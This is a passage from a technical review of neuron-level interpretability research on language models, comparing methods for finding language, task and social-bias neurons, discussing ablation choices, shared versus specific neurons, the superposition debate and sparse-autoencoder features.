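The researchers compared the methods' selectivity by calculating their damage ratios with equal numbers of neurons. DLN's ratio was 4 to 8 times LAPE's on Llama and 18 to 32 times on SmolLM3-3B. It was much closer to the newer variant's ratio, at 1.1 to 1.9 times on Llama and 2.6 to 3.5 times on SmolLM3-3B.

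Selectivity fell as the sets of neurons grew. On SmolLM3, DLN's ratio dropped from 146 with 3,885 neurons to 69 with 12,444, while LAPE's dropped from 10 to 8. For DLN, damage to other languages rose only from about 0.003 to 0.004. Average damage to the target languages fell from 0.40 to 0.29, mainly because the larger set included more groups of three languages whose neurons had little effect. For single languages, damage to the target rose from 1.47 to 1.64.

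The neurons matter for answering questions as well as predicting text. On a multiple-choice reading test, replacing DLN's neurons lowered Llama's accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 9.4 points with DLN and 7.0 with LAPE. Accuracy in other languages hardly changed on the reading test with either method, and on the mathematics problems it fell by 0.2 points with DLN and 0.9 with LAPE.

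### English neurons that are quiet in English

LAPE and its variant found few English neurons in Llama, and replacing them had almost no effect. DLN found 188, and replacing them raised the error on English by 1.47. About 70% of the neurons DLN found have a negative average activation on English text, which the researchers present as evidence that negative activations carry information about language.

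But most of the neurons that DLN counts as specific to English are probably better described as neurons for every language except English. Their average activation is 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages. DLN assigns a neuron to the smaller group of languages even if it is more active for the larger group, so a neuron that fires in six languages and is inactive in the seventh counts as specific to the seventh.

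Such a neuron can still help determine the output language. When the researchers set the negative English neurons to their average for other languages and activated the neurons of a chosen target language, Llama switched from English to that language 75% of the time. The same procedure worked 15% of the time with the positive English neurons and 1% with LAPE's English neurons. For switching into English, the positive neurons and LAPE's both worked over 95% of the time, and the negative ones worked 71% of the time.

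The researchers call the negative neurons undetectable to methods based on firing rates, which is true of LAPE but not of every such method. Suppose a neuron fires on 20% of English tokens and 80% of tokens in each of the other six languages. Its entropy is 1.89 nats, close to the maximum of 1.95, so LAPE rejects it. MAD uses the absolute difference from the average firing rate, so it scores the neuron 0.51 for English and only 0.09 for any other language.

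The researchers did not test MAD or ConAct, so it is unclear how much of DLN's advantage comes from using activation values and how much from LAPE being a weak baseline. Most of DLN's neurons for the other six languages in Llama have a clearly positive average activation on their own language and an average close to zero over the remaining languages. A good score based on firing rates might also find many of these neurons.

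Counting has a clearer disadvantage when researchers measure the full product of gate and input instead of the gate output alone. Selecting neurons in Llama by this product lowered LAPE's damage ratio from 22.8 to 4.5, and DLN's from 274 to 194. A positive product could come from two positive factors or two negative ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) points out that the four possible sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

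### Zero or an average value?

As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes, zero is not a special value for a model, so setting a neuron to zero can put it in a state that is unusual for the input. The usual alternative is to set the neuron to its average over a set of inputs, which removes information that varies across the inputs and keeps what is constant, such as generic grammar processing (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). But in the image networks studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, replacing units with their averages did significantly more damage than zeroing them.

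DLN's average leaves out the target language, so it also inserts a value typical of other languages. DLN uses this average because it defines a language neuron by how its activations differ between languages. LAPE only considers whether a neuron is on or off, so zero is a natural replacement in that method. DLN's average also keeps activations within their normal range.

The choice between zeroing a neuron and setting it to a fixed value can reverse which language it seems to serve. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −0.1 in English and 1.0 in the six other languages. Zeroing it barely changes anything in English but removes its usual contribution in the other six, so it looks specific to every language except English. Setting it to 1.0 switches it on in English and leaves the other six unchanged, so it looks specific to English. Low damage to other languages is therefore partly a result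 of how the second test works. Zeroing is the more relevant test for a researcher who wants to delete a model's knowledge of English, and zeroing DLN's English neurons has little effect on English.

The researchers checked that using averages did not put LAPE at a disadvantage. In Llama, setting LAPE's neurons to averages did at least as much damage as zeroing them in every language. The exceptions in SmolLM3 and Qwen3-4B were small, such as a drop from 0.98 to 0.93 for Japanese in SmolLM3. The control with random neurons, described earlier, also shows that the size of the change alone doesn't explain DLN's results.

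The replacement value also matters for Spanish and French. Replacing the activations of DLN's Spanish neurons with averages does 11 times as much damage as zeroing them, and doing the same to its French neurons does 4 times as much. The Spanish result is odd, because those neurons' average over other languages is −0.01, so a typical one should end up in nearly the same state either way. A few unusual neurons may be responsible. About 2% of the 616, or a dozen, have a negative average in Spanish, and if they are strongly active in other languages, replacing their activations with averages switches them on. Repeating the test without that dozen would show whether they cause most of the damage.

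### Chinese and Japanese as one group

DLN assigned only 27 neurons in Llama to Chinese alone, and replacing them raised the error by 0.009, whereas replacing LAPE's 715 raised it by 0.332. But DLN also assigned 376 neurons to groups of two or three languages that include Chinese, 232 of them to Chinese and Japanese together. Replacing those 232 raised the error by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. So DLN did find neurons that affect Chinese, but they are specific to the pair of languages, not to Chinese alone.

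The same grouping appeared in the other models. In Aya-23-8B, a model trained for multilingual use, replacing the Chinese-specific neurons raised the error on Chinese by 0.25, and replacing the shared neurons as well raised it by 2.36.

The researchers attribute the link to the characters that the two languages share. That is plausible, since *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* found that many of LAPE's language neurons depend on script. To test this, one could rewrite the Japanese texts entirely in kana, the Japanese syllabic scripts, and see whether the group still forms. Other pairs had much weaker links. DLN found 129 neurons for French and Spanish together and 26 for Indonesian and Vietnamese, and replacing them had little effect in Llama.

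### Why cultures are a harder case

The researchers tested DLN only on languages, which, unlike cultures, affect almost every token of a text. Two distributions overlap by less than 0.40 only if more than 60% of the tokens in one text would need different activations to match the other's distribution. Suppose a neuron responds only to the names of Ethiopian dishes and places, which make up 5% of the tokens in questions about Ethiopia. Its activation distributions for questions about Ethiopia and questions about Norway would overlap by at least 0.95, however strongly it responds to those names.

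DLN would still select some neurons, because its threshold is a percentile and would rise with the overlaps. But the neurons with the least overlap might respond to some persistent difference between the sets of questions, such as picture size, rather than to cultural knowledge. Comparing each neuron's strongest activation per question, much as CULNIG does with attribution scores, would give rare responses more weight.

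## Are neurons shared by related concepts noise or part of the knowledge?

Suppose that switching off a model's neurons for Danish also makes the model worse at Swedish. Some of those neurons may be generic ones that every language needs, for example to handle punctuation. Some may encode what Danish and Swedish share, such as vocabulary, and these are part of what the model knows about Danish. Others may mix Danish with unrelated things, which happen to include Swedish.

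### Three patterns of damage

Generic neurons should harm all other concepts about equally, shared neurons should harm only related concepts, and mixed neurons should harm a scattered few. Here are three invented masks for Danish, with changes in percentage points:

| Mask contains | Danish | Swedish | Norwegian | Turkish | Thai | Hindi | Average cross-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic neurons | −10 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
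| Shared neurons | −10 | −11 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Mixed neurons | −10 | 0 | −1 | −12 | 0 | −7 | −4 |

The self-cross gap, the usual summary, is −6 for all three masks, so it can't be used to tell them apart. But someone who wants to remove Danish without harming Thai could safely use the mask with shared neurons, though not the one with generic neurons.

With real data, the patterns are harder to see. Any mask can easily disrupt some concepts, such as the Spanish questions in the study by Yamamoto and colleagues, so researchers need to compare each drop with that concept's usual drop. Noise can also look like scattered damage. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ConAct masks change 4.25% of the answers about other cultures. With about 200 questions per culture, the change in one culture's accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, more than twice the average cross-effect. Researchers should also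 decide which concepts are related before looking at the results, since almost any two cultures have something in common.

Even if switching off neurons damages a related concept, that doesn't prove the neurons hold common knowledge. A more direct test would compare the effects on different kinds of questions within each concept. Chinese and Japanese, for example, share characters but not grammar. If the neurons that DLN assigned to both languages encode the characters, switching them off should affect words written in those characters much more than the grammar of either language.

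### Shared neurons in four picture tasks

Tasks can share neurons, as languages can. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four tasks with the same 12,000 photographs: answering a question, reading text in the picture, writing a caption, and finding the right caption among 50 (retrieval). Only the instructions differed between tasks, so differences between the pictures can't explain why the tasks rely on different neurons.

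Their method, HONES, scores a neuron by how much its contribution to the answer depends on the attention heads that supply it with information:

1. Replace one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and measure how much the model's performance on the task falls. Keep the 30 most important heads in LLaVA, or 25 in Qwen.
2. Multiply each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt by its output vector, and take the dot product with a vector that represents the correct answer. This gives the neuron's direct contribution, $c_n$.
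3. Replace each of the important heads again, and measure how much the neuron's contribution falls.

The final score is a weighted average of these falls:

$$I_n = \sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; c_n - c_n^{(h)}\big)\big]$$

Here $c_n^{(h)}$ is the contribution with head $h$ replaced, and $w_h$ is larger for more important heads. If a neuron contributes 0.8 no matter which head is replaced, it scores zero. If its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when a particular head is replaced, it scores 0.4 for that head. HONES therefore ignores neurons that favour the same answer regardless of the picture.

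It also excludes every neuron in the layers before the first important head, because replacing a head can't change earlier layers. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found the top neurons mainly in layers 10 to 20 and after layer 25.

They then switched off the top 1% of neurons for each task. The table gives the average drop over the four tasks, as a percentage of the original score:

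| Ranking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Entropy of firing | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Firing frequency | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Average activation | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| HONES without the heads | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| HONES with random heads | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| HONES | 18.4 | 21.9 |

Disabling the neurons that HONES finds does about twice as much damage as disabling those from the best activation-based ranking, and choosing the right heads clearly helps. On picture questions, HONES also caused larger drops than the filtered attribution method of Chen and colleagues, at 27.3% against 20.8% in LLaVA and 36.5% against 24.5% in Qwen.

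However, the frequency baseline is weak. It counts a neuron as active on an input if the neuron fires on at least one token. A neuron that fires independently on 2% of tokens would fire at least once in 99.8% of 300-token inputs, so most neurons probably get nearly the same score. Each of the three activation-based rankings also has the same drop on text reading in both models (10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87%), so one model's figures are probably a copying error.

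A larger drop doesn't mean that the neurons are more specific, because these are all self-effects. To examine sharing, Wang and colleagues grouped the selected neurons by the tasks for which they ranked in the top 1%, then switched off each group separately. Switching off neurons shared between tasks generally hurt performance more than switching off neurons selected for only one task, especially when one of the tasks sharing them was answering questions about pictures.

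For every task except captioning, the most damaging group of neurons was one shared by exactly two tasks. This suggests that the important shared neurons aren't simply generic, since generic neurons should be in the group shared by all four tasks. For captioning, the most damaging group involved text reading, but after the researchers removed the text from the pictures, the most damaging group was the one captioning shared with picture questions.

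This result may overstate the importance of shared neurons for two reasons. Wang and colleagues compared the most damaging of several shared groups with a single task-specific group, which gave shared neurons more chances to show a large effect. Selection errors also bias the comparison towards shared neurons. Suppose half of the roughly 5,300 neurons selected for each task in Qwen are random mistakes. Only about 1% of one task's mistakes, or 27 neurons, would also appear in another task's list by chance. Nearly all the mistakes would therefore be in the task-specific group, so shared neurons would look more important even if genuine task-specific neurons mattered just as much.

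Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the models by scaling the neurons in the most damaging group for each task. They learned one multiplier per neuron and left the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy on picture questions rose from 65.2% to 67.3% in LLaVA and from 67.5% to 69.1% in Qwen, while scaling random neurons had almost no effect. The same multipliers gave smaller gains on other datasets. For most tasks the scaled neurons were shared ones, so at least some shared neurons help with the task being tested. The gains don't show how the same scaling would affect the other tasks.

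### Importance alone favours shared neurons

An importance score has no reason to penalise sharing. Suppose a neuron's contribution to a concept has three parts: $g$, which it contributes to every concept, $r$, which it contributes only to a family of related concepts, and $s$, which it contributes to the target alone. With 25 concepts, three of them in the target's family, the scores for the target are:

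| Comparison | Score | If $g=0.2$, $r=0.3$, $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (importance alone) | $g + r + s$ | 0.60 |
| Minus the average concept | $\tfrac{22}{25}r + \tfrac{24}{25}s$ | 0.36 |
| Minus the runner-up | $s$ | 0.10 |

As with MAD and ConAct, subtracting the average keeps most of what related concepts share, while subtracting the runner-up removes it. A neuron that contributes 0.2 to the target and nothing to any other concept would rank below this neuron on the first two scores and above it on the third.

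Which ranking is better depends on what the researcher wants to do. A researcher who wants to change answers about Spain without affecting answers about Mexico has reason to exclude neurons that serve both. But excluding them would leave out a large part of the explanation of how a model answers questions about Spain. It is also a problem for erasing knowledge, because the model may still be able to answer using the shared neurons.

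### How far do kinds of social bias overlap?

Related concepts can share so many neurons that a mask limited to concept-specific neurons contains almost none. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* looks for neurons behind seven kinds of bias in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The researchers gave the models sentences such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things" and compared the probability of the more stereotypical answer ("Women") with that of the less stereotypical one ("Men").

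They scored each neuron with integrated gap gradients, which apply the integrated gradients described earlier to the gap between the two probabilities. For a single neuron at a single token, the score is the gap with the neuron active minus the gap with it switched off. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30 with the neuron and 0.45 and 0.33 without it, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.12, so the score is 0.08. A neuron that raises both probabilities equally scores zero, so the method excludes many neurons that only help the model fill in blanks.

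Switching off these neurons lowered a measure of bias by 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, 26% in Olmo-3-7B and 22% in Gemma-3-4b. Switching off neurons chosen by an entropy score lowered it by 20%, 5% and 1%, respectively. The entropy method compared stereotypical sentences with Wikipedia text, so it may have selected neurons that respond to style rather than stereotypes.

Part of the large reduction in Llama's bias score may also come from damage to its ability to answer questions, since it lost about 10 points on general knowledge tests. The bias measure uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something, and the score is zero if half of the wrong answers are stereotypical. A model that guessed at random would therefore appear unbiased.

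The researchers then selected the top 500 neurons for each language and each kind of bias. Pairs of languages shared 6.6% to 30.6% of their neurons, and pairs of biases shared 11.4% to 80.8%. Two random sets of 500 from Llama's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons would share less than one neuron on average, so even the smallest overlaps are far above chance.

When the masks for two kinds of bias overlap by 80.8%, they share 404 of their 500 neurons, so removing the shared neurons would leave only 96 in each. In Gemma, the neurons for nationality bias overlap with those for the other six kinds by 60.1% on average. At least one of those overlaps must be at least that high, so no more than 199 of the 500 neurons can be unique to nationality bias. Disability bias in Llama would be much easier to isolate because its average overlap is 14.2%.

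These overlaps don't show whether the shared neurons encode a common stereotype or something more generic. For example, a neuron that makes the model more confident in whichever word it already prefers would widen the gap on many kinds of prompt. Most of Llama's bias neurons are in its last two layers, where such an effect seems plausible. Switching off the neurons for one kind of bias and measuring each of the other six separately, using the patterns described above, would help distinguish these explanations.

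The researchers suggest that biases about gender, nationality and social class are central to how models handle other biases, because the neurons for these three overlap the most with those for the rest. Their figures only partly support this, since gender has the lowest average overlap of the seven biases in Gemma, and religion has the highest in Olmo.

They also suggest that Filipino shares fewer bias neurons with other languages because models are trained on less Filipino text. But the Filipino data they used to find neurons covered only gender and sexual orientation, while the data for the other languages covered more kinds of bias. This difference could lower the overlap even if the model handled each bias the same way in every language.

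### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Neurons that mix unrelated concepts would be a more basic problem, because no ranking could find a concept-specific neuron if none existed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

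Researchers call neurons that respond to more than one concept polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, a network might use two neurons to represent two concepts with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$. If one neuron computes $f_1 + f_2$ and the other $f_1 - f_2$, both respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Switching off either neuron would affect both concepts.

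*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early examples. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they have in common.

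Cammarata proposes that a neuron detecting one concept often comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A small vision network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave similarly, whether Spain and Mexico share a neuron may depend partly on model size.

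The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron might respond to closely related idioms in French and another language. A researcher studying what neurons do could reasonably say that this neuron has one job, but one looking for neurons specific to French would have to classify it as shared.

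Reactions to the essay were mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that the field still understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

In November, Tigges and colleagues provided more detailed evidence by grouping each neuron's strong activations according to which other neurons caused them and which used them. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron that also had a rare role involving tornadoes. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test for culture neurons, since a description such as "Scandinavian food" would do well without distinguishing Denmark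 from Norway.

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Removing a neuron with a single, clear function can still affect unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off could therefore harm answers about both computer security and the Bible.

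Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is fairly good evidence that shared neurons can be part of the knowledge. For example, a model might answer a question about a Danish dish by combining neurons for Scandinavia, fish and bread, none of which is specific to Denmark.

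Some of the disagreement is about how many neurons a model needs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) kept only the strongest neurons on each token in 23 models and allowed prediction error to rise by 2.9%, as in the test by Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The test by Tigges and colleagues left one always-active part of the model untouched. If that part is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

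These numbers make it less likely that a few hundred neurons contain everything a large model uses to answer questions about a culture. They are still consistent with the claim, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested, that most neurons have one main function. A larger model could use more neurons because each has a narrower function.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. So single neurons carry enough meaning to be useful for detection and steering.

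### Would sparse-autoencoder features be more specific?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is meant to have one meaning, so the autoencoder could in principle separate concepts that share a neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applies a version of LAPE to these features instead of to neurons.

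The researchers studied 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features for each layer. They kept features that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text examples for at least one language. They assigned each feature to every language in which its firing probability was at least half its highest value, and called a feature language-specific if it was assigned to only one language.

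This rule resembles ConAct in comparing the top language with the others, but it uses a ratio instead of a difference. A feature with firing probabilities of 0.90 and 0.46 for its top two languages therefore counts as shared, while one with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.05 counts as specific, even though its margin is much smaller (0.07 versus 0.44).

Out of about two million features, 540 were specific to one language. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others. Features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, like the language-specific ones, whereas features shared by nine to fifteen were mostly in the early and middle layers. This supports treating shared and generic units as different, since they tend to be in different parts of the model.

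Some of the features were broad, though. An automatic description of one English feature lists idioms, filler words, pronouns and auxiliary verbs, and another lists dates, numbers and punctuation in formal writing. The 10% threshold favours such features, because it would exclude a feature that responds only to the names of Ethiopian dishes and places if these make up 5% of the text.

It is also unclear how much researchers gain by using autoencoder features instead of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and using neurons doesn't require training a second network. Even a perfect autoencoder could only separate concepts that a neuron mixes. If Chinese and Japanese text uses the same character, a feature for that character will still activate on both languages.
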